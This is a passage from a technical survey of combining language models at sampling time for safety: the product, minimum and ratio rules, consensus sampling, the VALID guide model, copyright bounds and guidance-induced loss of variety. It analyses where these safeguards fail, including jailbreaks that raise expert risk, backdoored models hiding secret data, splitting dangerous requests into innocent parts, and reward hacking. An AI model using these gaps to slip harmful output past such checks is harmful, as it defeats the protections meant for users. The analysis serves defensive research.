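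The minimum rule has a simpler bound. The smaller of two probabilities is never larger than the expert's, so the unsafe responses have a total weight of at most E(U). The same argument applies to the base model:

Minimum risk ≤ smaller of B(U) and E(U) / Z

| Rule | Limit on risk at overlap 0.5 | Limit on risk at overlap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10% | 10% |
| Product | 0.9% | 45% |
| Minimum | 0.02% | 1% |

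The table makes the minimum rule look slightly better than it is. The rule's overlap is the sum of the smaller probabilities, which is never more than the product rule's total for the same two models. In the three-token example, the total is 0.15 for the minimum rule and 0.454 for the product rule.

Hölder's inequality applies only to weights between 0 and 1, so the product bound does not cover guidance that extrapolates beyond the expert. For example, decoding-time realignment at λ = 2 squares the aligned model's probability and divides by the starting model's. Suppose the starting model gives an unsafe text a probability of 10⁻⁸, the aligned model gives it 10⁻⁵, and the two are otherwise nearly identical. The text's unnormalized probability becomes 10⁻¹⁰/10⁻⁸, or 0.01. The combined model writes it about 1% of the time, a thousand times as often as the aligned model.

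### Overlap shrinks as responses get longer

Two models can assign similar probabilities to each token and still overlap very little on whole responses. If the product rule's total is 0.95 at every token, the overlap after 100 tokens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. With that overlap, the product bound in the worked example is about 76%. As the previous section explained, samplers that combine models token by token do not sample from the whole-text distribution, but similar bounds hold for them, with Z replaced by the smallest product of per-token totals along any unsafe text.

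The decline need not continue at a constant rate, because two models may assign different probabilities to the opening of a response but similar probabilities to the rest once the opening is fixed. For a harmful request, however, a base model and a safety expert usually differ on whether to give the information at all, and this difference may recur at every step of a compliant answer.

### The ratio rule has no veto

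The ratio rule uses the expert's probability only through the correction E(y)/A(y), so a low E(y) does not by itself make y unlikely. Consider a correct recipe for a toxin that the large base model would write with probability 0.2. The small expert and its untuned version have not learned the chemistry, so each gives the recipe a probability of 10⁻¹². Their ratio is one, so the recipe's weight before rescaling stays at 0.2 at any guidance strength. Its weight would be 10⁻¹² under the minimum rule and about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ under the product rule with equal weights.

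The selectivity that makes an anti-expert attractive is therefore also a weakness, because it cancels the small model's lack of knowledge, which is sometimes what makes a small model safe.

A bound still exists, though it depends on a different quantity. If c is the largest value of E(y)/A(y) among the unsafe responses, then

Ratio risk ≤ B(U) · c^α / Z

For c to be small, safety tuning must have lowered the small model's probability for every unsafe response in U, including those far beyond its ability to write. But c can also be greater than one. If tuning raised the probability of an unsafe text from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the ratio rule would multiply the base model's weight for that text by 100, even though the expert would almost never produce it. Razin and colleagues found that a model can score answers it cannot write, which gives some reason to hope that c is often small. This does not ensure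 that c is small, so proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning have no guarantee about unsafe outputs.

### Copyright protection by combination

The first proofs of this kind for language models concerned a different harm, the copying of copyrighted text. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one trained without access to a particular work. A model is *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most *k* bits. Under the paper's stricter measure of divergence, no response can be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. The same limit holds for any set of responses, including the set of all those substantially similar to the work.

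Their construction needs no list of protected works:

1. Split the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one of them.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Combine the two models with the minimum rule, or with the product rule at equal weights.

If one half of the data contains a given work, the model trained on the other half was not trained on it and serves as the safe model. The minimum rule gives any response a probability of at most the safe model's probability divided by the overlap, so *k* is at most log₂(1/Z). For the product rule, the KL divergences from the combination to the two models add up to 2 · log₂(1/Z). This guarantee is weaker because KL divergence is an average, and it limits the probability of copying only under an extra assumption about how much the log-ratio varies.

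Suppose two models each reproduce a different memorised text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Neither model can produce the other's text, so both rules remove the two texts completely and leave the shared behaviour, without anyone having to know which model memorised which text.

Vyas and colleagues tested the construction on language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, training two models of each size on separate parts of a web corpus. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the models they came from. The minimum rule's bound averaged 0.228 bits per token for the larger pair, about 7% of the entropy of the next-token distribution, and 0.508 bits, or 13%, for the smaller pair.

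At 0.228 bits per token, a 100-token response uses 22.8 bits, which lets the risk grow by a factor of about 7 million. The risk of copying stays negligible even then, because a model that has never seen a particular 100-token passage would write it with a probability of very roughly 2⁻³²⁰. But the bound doesn't limit harmful content. Dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, so the expert's total risk may be something like 0.0001 however long the response is. Multiplying that by 7 million gives 700, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. These pairs also shared an architecture, a training method and a source of data. A base model and an expert trained to refuse would probably overlap less on harmful requests.

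*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) shows that the combined model can reproduce a work verbatim when the two models' overlap is low. Cohen defines a training algorithm that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work word for word when a prompt contains that description. After the data is split, only one of the two models holds the work, and it returns the work with certainty. The other model spreads its probability over ordinary text. The copied work is the only response both models could give, so after rescaling, the combined model gives it with probability one. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because the overlap on that prompt is so small that *k* is huge.

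### Spending a fixed budget

A later method avoids the dependence on overlap by fixing the permitted divergence in advance. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) pairs a risky model with a single safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the sampler finds the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within a set KL divergence of the safe model's. The solution is the product rule, with weights that the sampler recalculates at every token. The sampler follows the risky model where the two models agree and moves towards the safe one where they disagree sharply.

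The divergences at successive tokens add up to the divergence for the whole text, so a limit, or budget, on their sum gives a guarantee for the entire response. The sampler saves unused budget from easy tokens for later ones. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains words that the risky model predicts far better than the safe model, a sign of memorised text.

He et al. measured how much each method narrowed the gap in copying between the risky and safe models. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap, their method kept the output most useful. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, search results supported 53% of the claims in generated biographies, compared with 9% for the safe model alone and 44% for the best competing method. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone.

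This arrangement closely resembles a base model joined to a safety expert, and He and colleagues suggest using it to enforce safety policies. That would require a far smaller budget than those they tested. If the expert's risk is 0.0001, a model that always responds unsafely can have a KL divergence from the expert of only 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Even a total budget of 1 permits a risk of about 16%. The smallest budget that He and colleagues tried was 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, or 20 in total before any deduction for the prompt. A budget of that size can be meaningful for verbatim copying, but it guarantees nothing about a broad category of harm.

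They also derived a version that limits the largest ratio between the probabilities instead of the average logarithm. This version gives a worst-case guarantee. In their tests, it produced more fluent but less factual text at the same level of copying.

### Consensus sampling: abstain when the models disagree

Rescaling makes low overlap dangerous because it inflates whatever weight remains until the total is one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) leaves out that step and lets the system decline to answer. Its method takes *n* models, a maximum number of rounds R, and the number *s* of models that the operator assumes are safe. The operator does not need to know which ones they are.

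1. Pick one of the *n* models at random and have it write a complete response.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *n* models gives to this response.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *n*. The result is between 0 and 1.
4. Return the response with that probability. Otherwise start again from step 1.
5. After R rounds without a returned response, abstain.

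If one model gives a response a high probability and the others give it a very low one, the ratio in step 3 is small and the method usually rejects the response. If all the models give it similar probabilities, the ratio is close to one.

The proof is short. In any round, a response comes up with a probability equal to the average over all *n* models, and the method accepts it with the ratio from step 3. Multiplying the two cancels the average over all models, which leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. That is no larger than the average over any particular group of *s* models, including the *s* models with the lowest risk. Adding over all unsafe responses and over R rounds gives

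Risk ≤ R · (average risk of the safest *s* models)

Overlap determines how often the method abstains but does not appear in this bound. The probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is calculated by averaging the *s* smallest probabilities for each response and summing these averages over all responses.

With one base model and one expert, *n* = 2, *s* = 1, and Z is the overlap of the minimum rule. In the worked example with R = 10, the risk is at most 0.1% whatever the overlap. The method abstains on about one in a thousand prompts if the overlap is 0.5, and 90% of the time if it is 0.01. Under the product rule, the same lack of agreement could have led to unsafe responses 45% of the time.

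Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method gives a stronger worst-case guarantee without abstaining more often. They also bound how often the method abstains when most of the models are safe. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. Bringing this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

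A base model and a single expert do not form a safe majority. The risk bound still holds, but either model can cause an abstention by giving low probability to whatever the other would write. Abstaining is a good outcome when the request is harmful but a loss when it is ordinary. Abstentions on ordinary requests could be common if the base model writes in a very different style from the expert.

Consensus sampling is meant for harms that nobody can see by inspecting a response, such as a security flaw planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in an image. Kalai and colleagues illustrated this with an image generator, 30 prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with *s* = 2 returned none in 30 trials. It abstained on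 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

With 30 trials, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. More importantly, this was a favourable case because the two honest sources were the same model sampled twice, so they assigned identical probabilities, which independently trained models would not do.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the greatest total probability across the models that favour it most. This fallback adds a second term to the risk bound, equal to (1 − Z)^R times the fallback's own risk. The paper treats this term as negligible because Z is greater than zero, but Z can still be tiny. With an overlap Z of 0.01 and ten rounds, the fallback would supply 90%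 of the answers.

The paper's experiments simulate unsafe models by altering the probability distributions of real ones. With a majority of safe models, the new method raised the share of prompts answered by a safe model from 20% under consensus sampling to 83%, and reduced abstention from 72% to zero. By subtraction, the share answered by an unsafe model also roughly doubled, from about 8% to 17%, although the paper presents the result as a large gain in safety. When the unsafe models colluded, that share rose from about 16% to 32%.

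### A guide that does not see the prompt

All the bounds so far depend on the expert's risk for the given prompt, which an attacker chooses. If some wording raises E(U) from 0.0001 to 0.5, every bound rises with it. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) remove this dependence with a guide model that never receives the prompt. They train the guide from scratch on text from a single subject, such as medicine, so that it gives off-topic text a very low probability.

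VALID has the large model write a complete response *y*, N tokens long, and compares its probability L(y) with the guide's probability G(y). It accepts the response if L(y) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where the operator sets *k*. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. The factor 2^(kN) grows with length because the gap between the two models' probabilities grows with every token.

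In a single attempt, the method returns a particular response with probability L(y) if it passes the test and zero if it does not. Either way, the probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding over T attempts gives, for every possible prompt,

Probability of returning *y* ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The right-hand side of the bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so the bound holds even for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. None of the other constructions has a prompt-independent bound.

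Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, using small guide models with 34 to 184 million parameters. With the threshold set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic test texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. They also measured how much the guarantee lowered the medical system's score. The large model, Llama 3 8B, scored 73.4% on a set of medical research questions. The score counts a correct answer only if VALID would have accepted the reference response. It fell to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic test text, and to 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

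These bounds apply to one exact text at a time. The risk of an unsafe answer is the total probability of all its possible wordings, which Emde and colleagues say is impractical to compute. If a harmful answer has ten billion usable wordings, a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on each allows a total probability of one.

A guide that is not given the prompt also cannot be used to check whether a response suits the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a correct answer when a user asks a tax chatbot how often a tax report is due, but VALID would also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. Small guides have trouble separating sentences similar in wording but opposite in meaning, so a medical guide might assign a dangerous dose about the same probability as a correct one. Emde and colleagues therefore say the method is probably incapable of "aligning the model, rather than shushing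 it". It can keep a chatbot on its subject, but a general assistant has no subject narrow enough for such a guide.

### Failures outside the bounds

Every bound in this section is relative to the risk of some model that somebody has already made safe. If all the models share a fault, the theorems still hold but do not protect against it. For example, if both a base model and its expert write code with a certain security flaw 5% of the time, no rule discussed here can guarantee a risk below 5%. Kalai and colleagues point out that this matters less for hidden triggers than for jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in several models to defeat consensus sampling, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models at once. An expert made by fine-tuning a smaller version of the base model is especially likely to share its faults.

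The bounds also apply to each response separately. A risk of 0.0001 per response gives a user who sends 10,000 prompts a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer. Emde and colleagues estimate that a service handling ten requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic answer a year.

Harm can also build up across responses that are each acceptable. Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per response, or about 3.5 bits for ten rounds. Each credit card number in their image experiment took up 67 bits, so after 20 responses the bound no longer rules out that an entire number has leaked. Cohen proves a more general result, that for any positive *k*, some models satisfy near access-freeness on every prompt but still let a user reconstruct the whole training set with more than 99% probability by asking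 enough questions. A user can exploit the same weakness by dividing a request for dangerous instructions into innocent-looking parts, because no individual answer belongs to U.

Cohen's proposed replacement applies to a user's whole interaction with a model. It requires that anyone who would be very unlikely to copy a work when using a model trained without it also be unlikely to copy it when using the real model. He proves that differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, can meet this standard if no protected work contributes to more than one item in the training data. This approach changes how developers train the model, which combining models at sampling time was supposed to avoid.

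Low overlap between honest models is the limit most likely to matter in practice, and Kalai and colleagues call it crucial. They suggest several ways to increase overlap. One is to restrict the method to short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, where safe models often agree. Another is to have several large models each give a short hint to the same small, trusted model, which then writes the response. The resulting distributions would differ only because of the hints, so they should overlap much more, but the small model would have to be good enough to use the hints.

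## Theory and measurement: strong guidance and the loss of variety

An operator who finds a combined model too compliant can raise the guidance strength without more training, but at strengths above 1 the sampler extrapolates past the tuned model. Strong guidance tends to make outputs more alike, and beyond some point it makes them worse. Most of the theory about these effects comes from image generation, where almost every modern text-to-image system uses guidance.

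### Guidance in diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Developers train it by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to estimate the score, the direction of change that would raise a noisy image's log-probability fastest. The sampler follows the estimated score from high noise to none.

Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network to work both with a condition, such as the label "dog", and without one. The guided sampler computes both scores at every step and combines them:

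Guided score = λ · (score with the condition) + (1 − λ) · (score without it)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary conditional generation, and larger values exaggerate whatever the condition adds. Adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the formula aims at the tilted distribution:

Tilted: P(x given c)^λ · P(x)^(1−λ) / Z

Here x is the image and c is the condition. Decoding-time realignment uses the same formula, but replaces the conditional model with the aligned model and the unconditional model with the starting model.

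### How the tilted distribution loses variety

If the base and expert distributions are both bell curves, the target can be calculated exactly, without sampling error. Suppose the base has mean 0 and variance 4, and the expert has mean μ and variance 1. Raising a bell curve to a power multiplies its precision (one divided by the variance) by that power, and multiplying curves adds their precisions. At λ = 3, the expert is raised to the power 3 and the base to the power −2, so the target's precision is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 2.5. Its variance is therefore 0.4, which makes it narrower than the expert, and its mean is 3μ/2.5 = 1.2μ, which overshoots the expert's mean.

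The result depends on which distribution is wider:

| λ | Base variance 4, expert 1 | Both variance 1 | Base variance 1, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean μ, variance 1 | mean μ, variance 1 | mean μ, variance 2 |
| 1.5 | mean 1.09μ, variance 0.73 | mean 1.5μ, variance 1 | mean 3μ, variance 4 |
| 3 | mean 1.2μ, variance 0.4 | mean 3μ, variance 1 | no valid distribution |
| 10 | mean 1.29μ, variance 0.13 | mean 10μ, variance 1 | no valid distribution |

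If the expert is narrower than the base, guidance reduces variety, but the overshoot never exceeds a third of μ. If the variances are equal, the distribution doesn't narrow and the overshoot has no limit. If the expert is wider, the ratio of its probability to the base's keeps growing with distance from the centre. From λ = 2 onwards, this growth outweighs the decline in probability, so the total is infinite and the formula no longer defines a probability distribution.

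This squeezing doesn't occur when the product rule combines two bell curves with weights between 0 and 1, because the combined precision is then an average of the two curves' precisions. It can occur with text. For example, if one model splits its probability between answers 1 and 2, and the other between answers 2 and 3, their product puts all its probability on answer 2.

Some loss is unavoidable when a sampler follows the condition more closely. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) measure alignment by the average log-ratio of conditional to unconditional probability, which is the image counterpart of the implicit reward. They prove that, at a given KL divergence from the conditional model, no distribution has higher alignment than the tilted one. This limit also applies to fine-tuned models. At strength λ, a small increase in alignment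 adds λ − 1 times as much divergence, so the same gain adds more divergence as λ grows. The theorem assumes exact denoisers. In tests on several image models, standard guidance fell short of the limit, and some alternative guidance methods came closer.

### Why guided samplers miss their target

At each noise level, a correct sampler would follow the score of the tilted distribution with noise added to it. The guided sampler instead tilts the noisy versions of the two original distributions, because it has access only to those. This gives a different distribution from tilting first and then adding noise. Suppose the unconditional variance is 2 and the conditional variance is 1, with both means at zero. At λ = 3, the tilted distribution has variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1.5. Adding the noise first gives variances of 3 and 2, and tilting then gives a variance of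 1.2.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved this example exactly for two standard samplers. DDIM is deterministic once it has its starting noise, while DDPM adds fresh noise at every step. Without guidance, the two generate the same distribution. With guidance, they differ from each other and from the target:

| λ | Target variance | DDPM | DDIM |
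|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

DDPM and DDIM both lose more variety than the formula requires. At high guidance strength, DDPM's variance is about half the target's, and DDIM's variance halves with each unit increase in λ.

Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, for any pair of distributions, guided DDPM is equivalent in the limit of very small steps to alternating between a DDIM step towards the ordinary conditional distribution and a random step that drifts towards the more probable regions of a tilted distribution. The tilted distribution has strength 2λ − 1 rather than λ, so if a user sets the strength to 3, the random steps target a strength of 5. In the example, the target variance at strength 5 is 0.33, which is closer to DDPM's 0.39 than the intended 0.5 is.

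Sampling error can also push outputs to the extremes of a class. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that guidance changes the output even for two classes that never overlap, when each occupies an interval on a line. Guidance should have no effect there, because every possible image belongs to its class with certainty and the tilted distribution is therefore the same at every strength above 1. Under strong guidance, however, the deterministic sampler places nearly all its samples near the edge of the class farthest from the other class. They also analysed two overlapping bell curves with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. For large λ, nearly all samples guided towards the class at 1 exceed √(λ − 1). At λ = 26 that threshold is 5, which is four standard deviations above the class's mean.

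These results assume perfect scores. Chidambaram and colleagues also showed that for any average error in the scores, however small, there are distributions for which strong enough guidance sends nearly all samples outside both classes. With perfect scores, the guided path swings beyond the edge of the data and then returns. Data rarely falls in that region, so errors there barely affect the average, but they can stop the path from returning. The theorem does not show that such cases are typical, but it offers an explanation for the distorted images that users see at high guidance.

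### Magnified features and the zero-noise sample

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the unconditional distribution as one bell curve and the conditional distribution as several clusters. Earlier analyses usually made the unconditional distribution the complicated one and the conditional distribution a single piece of it. The paper departs from them because unconditional models produce worse images in practice, which suggests that they capture less. Assuming that every cluster has the same spread as the unconditional curve and lies equally far from its centre, the paper derives an exact expression for the output of the deterministic sampler, which combines two effects.

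Feature magnification exaggerates whatever distinguishes a cluster from the average image. It multiplies the cluster's variance and its displacement from the unconditional centre by λ. At λ = 10, clusters at −3 and 3 would move to −30 and 30.

The other effect pulls samples together. The magnified distribution would result if the starting noise also had λ times its usual variance, but the sampler starts from ordinary noise. It therefore produces too many of the images that arise from small starting values. The image it overproduces most is the zero-noise sample, the one it would generate from a starting point of exactly zero. If *d* is the distance of a starting point from zero, measured in units of the shared spread, the magnified distribution's density gets multiplied by a factor proportional to

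exp(−d² · (λ − 1) / 2λ)

As λ grows, the fraction (λ − 1)/2λ rises towards ½ but never reaches it. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the factor never makes the output narrower than a bell curve with the clusters' original spread, so some variety should survive at any guidance strength.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption of equal spread. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the conditional distribution is narrower than the unconditional one, and the variance falls towards zero. The columns of the bell-curve table show the same contrast. Whether guidance eliminates the variety in a model's output depends partly on how much narrower the conditional distribution is than the unconditional one.

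Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models they trained on ImageNet. Stronger guidance pushed clusters of images along the predicted directions and had no net effect along randomly chosen ones. To test collapse most directly, they chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types, such as an animal facing left or right, and used 512 starting points per prompt. As guidance grew stronger, the type shown by the zero-noise sample became more common, but the other type did not disappear.

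One weakness is that the reference image was an approximation. Starting from exactly zero often produced badly distorted images, so only the coarse structure of the starting noise was removed. The even split also made the prompts well suited to detecting a shift, so the size of the effect on ordinary prompts is unknown.

### What carries over to text

Language models have no noise levels, and tokens have no edges for samples to drift towards. The closest theory concerns masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) derives the guided distribution for texts of one and two tokens, assuming exact probabilities and no numerical error.

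When the output is a single token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. If the requested class shares no tokens with other classes, guidance changes nothing at any strength, unlike in the image case. If the classes overlap, guidance moves probability from the shared tokens to those unique to the requested class.

With two tokens, the output no longer matches the tilted distribution. The probability of each text is off by a factor that depends on the same rescaling totals that cause the token-level error in ordinary language models. A left-to-right sampler divides by the total computed after the first token is chosen. The masked model can fill the two blanks in either order, so it averages the reciprocals of two totals, one for each order.

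These totals are below 1 for the product rule with weights between 0 and 1, but above 1 for extrapolation, so the error reverses direction. Suppose that in the earlier two-step case, the starting model and the aligned model choose openings A and B equally often but disagree about what follows A. At λ = 2, the exact tilted distribution gives "A, then y" a probability of 89%, because the aligned model writes it nine times as often as the starting model does. The token-level sampler gives it only 50%, so it keeps more variety here than exact sampling would, whereas the image samplers in Bradley and Nakkiran's example kept less. If B is a refusal, token-level sampling also leaves the refusal rate at 50%, while exact sampling would lower it to 11%.

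Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied guidance to language models directly. The expert was a model given the prompt, and the anti-expert was the same model without it. On about 33,000 examples with a 7-billion-parameter base model, guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and it is zero when only one token is possible. The instruction-tuned version of the model had similar entropy, so guidance narrowed the output about as much as instruction tuning did, but the two methods favored largely different tokens.

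They also measured what the narrowing costs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The figures are for a 350-million-parameter code model:

| Guidance strength | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 10 attempts | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extrapolation) | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

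A guidance strength of 1.1 slightly improved results on a single attempt but already reduced the number of problems solved within 100 attempts. The model stopped solving many problems that it had occasionally solved without guidance. Average scores on single responses can therefore improve while rare correct answers disappear.

The useful range of guidance strengths varies by task. When Sanchez and colleagues used guidance to make a chatbot follow an instruction about style, human raters liked a strength of 3 best, and the answers stayed relevant to the user's question up to about 4. The same strength may have a much larger or smaller effect in a safety combination, which contrasts two models with different training rather than two prompts for one model, as in these experiments.

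### Incoherence and filters on implausible tokens

Liu and colleagues tested decoding-time realignment with λ well above 1. In the fake-credit-card example, words ran together at λ = 10. The researchers also asked Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. The model did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

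They interpret the copying as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. A reward against additions favours copying because it adds no new content, and retraining with a lighter penalty could have the same result. The stray characters are harder to attribute to the reward. A likely cause is that extrapolation amplifies errors in the probabilities of very rare tokens.

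Suppose the starting model gives a sensible token a probability of 0.5 and the aligned model gives it 0.9. A junk token has a probability of one in a million under the starting model and one in 100,000 under the aligned model, a difference with no practical meaning. The aligned model's probability is 1.8 times the starting model's for the sensible token and 10 times for the junk token. At λ = 5, the junk token has about 1% of the two tokens' combined weight. At λ = 10 it has 98%, although both models almost rule it out. The formula never fails outright when the list of tokens is finite, as it can for bell curves, but the junk token's growing weight is a similar problem. The example also resembles the theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues on score errors, because in both cases strong guidance depends on estimates for outputs that are rare in the models' training data.

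High strength does not always cause incoherence. Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation model on human preferences, realigned it at strengths up to 10, and compared the results with models retrained at the matching penalties. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 test posts. Realigned and retrained models generally agreed well even at strengths above 1, and some of the lighter penalties improved on the original model. This suggests that λ has no universal limit and that operators have to find the limit for each pair of models.

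A plausibility filter removes junk tokens before guidance can amplify them. *DExperts* filtered tokens by total probability. A common alternative keeps every token that is at least some fraction, such as a tenth, as probable as the top token. Either filter would remove the junk token in the example.

A filter that uses the base model's probabilities can also delete a refusal, as the *DExperts* filter would in the earlier three-token example. The one-tenth rule keeps "Sorry" in that example because its probability, 0.1, is above the threshold of 0.06, but the rule would delete it if an attacker's prompt raised "Sure" to 0.9 and lowered "Sorry" to 0.03. Applying the rule to the expert's probabilities instead leaves "Sorry" as the only option, so the filter alone forces a refusal. But with a small expert, this filter would also delete correct answers that only the large model can produce. Keeping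 any token that passes for either model avoids both problems, but it admits "Sure" again and relies on guidance to suppress it.

A filter can make the output coherent, but it does not restore variety. As the guidance strength rises, the sampler increasingly picks whichever token has the highest ratio among those that pass the filter.

### Fine-tuning also narrows the output

A fair comparison has to count the variety that fine-tuning removes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that preference training with a KL penalty can reduce variety even at its optimum. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimum multiplies that answer's original probability by p^(1/β), and the other's by (1 − p)^(1/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer one of them, the tuned model gives that answer 60% of the time with β = 1,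 matching the raters, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A combination that faithfully imitates preference training also reproduces this loss of variety, and realigning the β = 0.1 model at λ = 2 would raise the figure from 98% to 99.97%.

Trained models are measurably much less varied, though the penalty is only one cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. In the Instruct version, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) removed 38% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 23%, and reinforcement learning removed 5%, leaving 34%. In the Think version, trained on reasoning traces from only two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed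 62% and DPO only 4%.

Of these stages, only DPO derives from the KL-penalised objective. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet models trained with it directly from the base model kept 93% of their diversity on average. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The Olmo runs may have stopped early in this decline, so their results do not refute the finding, but they suggest that the training data can matter more than the penalty.

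The table shows measurements of guidance alongside measurements of fine-tuning. The figures for Zephyr, the model family that Liu and colleagues also realigned, come from *The Alignment Tax* (2026). Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, counted how many different answers Llama 3 8B gave in ten attempts at open-ended requests.

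| Change to the model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, Falcon 7B | Next-token entropy | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Guidance at strength 2, CodeGen 350M | Problems solved in 100 attempts | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| DPO, Zephyr | Next-token entropy | 1.175 | 0.776 |
| DPO, Olmo 3 Instruct | Diversity of meaning, relative to base | 62% | 39% |
| All alignment training, Llama 3 8B | Different answers in 10 | 8.13 | 2.58 |

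Fine-tuning appears to reduce variety more than guidance does, but the rows differ in model, prompts and measure, and the guidance rows don't involve safety. These results therefore do not establish that a combined safety model would produce more varied outputs than a fine-tuned one.

Some of the lost variety is also harmless. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a more accurate model has lower entropy because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its correct answers are as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct outputs, about 83% of the decline remained on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. Safety comparisons need to make the same distinction, because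 a model that stops giving harmful answers necessarily loses the variety those answers contributed.

Combining models can recover variety if the base model is still one of them. Wang and colleagues built a sampler that switches between a base model and its aligned version at each token. It uses the base model where many continuations are plausible, and the aligned model for tokens such as punctuation and function words. On a joint measure of diversity and quality, their best version beat the strongest competing sampling method by 21.3%. But they studied the trade-off between variety and general quality, not safety, and the base model's more varied answers to a harmful request would include harmful ones.

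The ratio rule lacks this built-in advantage because it transfers everything that fine-tuning changed in the small model, including any loss of variety on harmless requests. An expert trained only to refuse harmful requests might avoid this loss, but an ordinary chat model used as the expert probably would not.

No published study appears to compare how varied the answers of combined and fine-tuned models are when the models are equally safe. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could adjust the guidance strength until both models refuse the same share of harmful requests, then sample each model repeatedly on harmless requests and count the different acceptable answers.

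## Experiments: how close combined models come to fine-tuned ones

The most direct way to test whether combining models can replace fine-tuning is to steer a large base model with small ones and compare the result with the developers' fine-tuned version of the same large model. Researchers usually report the share of the gap closed, which is the combined model's gain over the base model divided by the fine-tuned model's gain. A share above 100% means the combined model scores higher than the fine-tuned one.

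### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

In 2024, Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to Meta's Llama 2 models. They steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models with the 7-billion chat model and its untuned version, at a guidance strength of 1. Averaged over five measures, the steered models closed 91% of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat model at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion.

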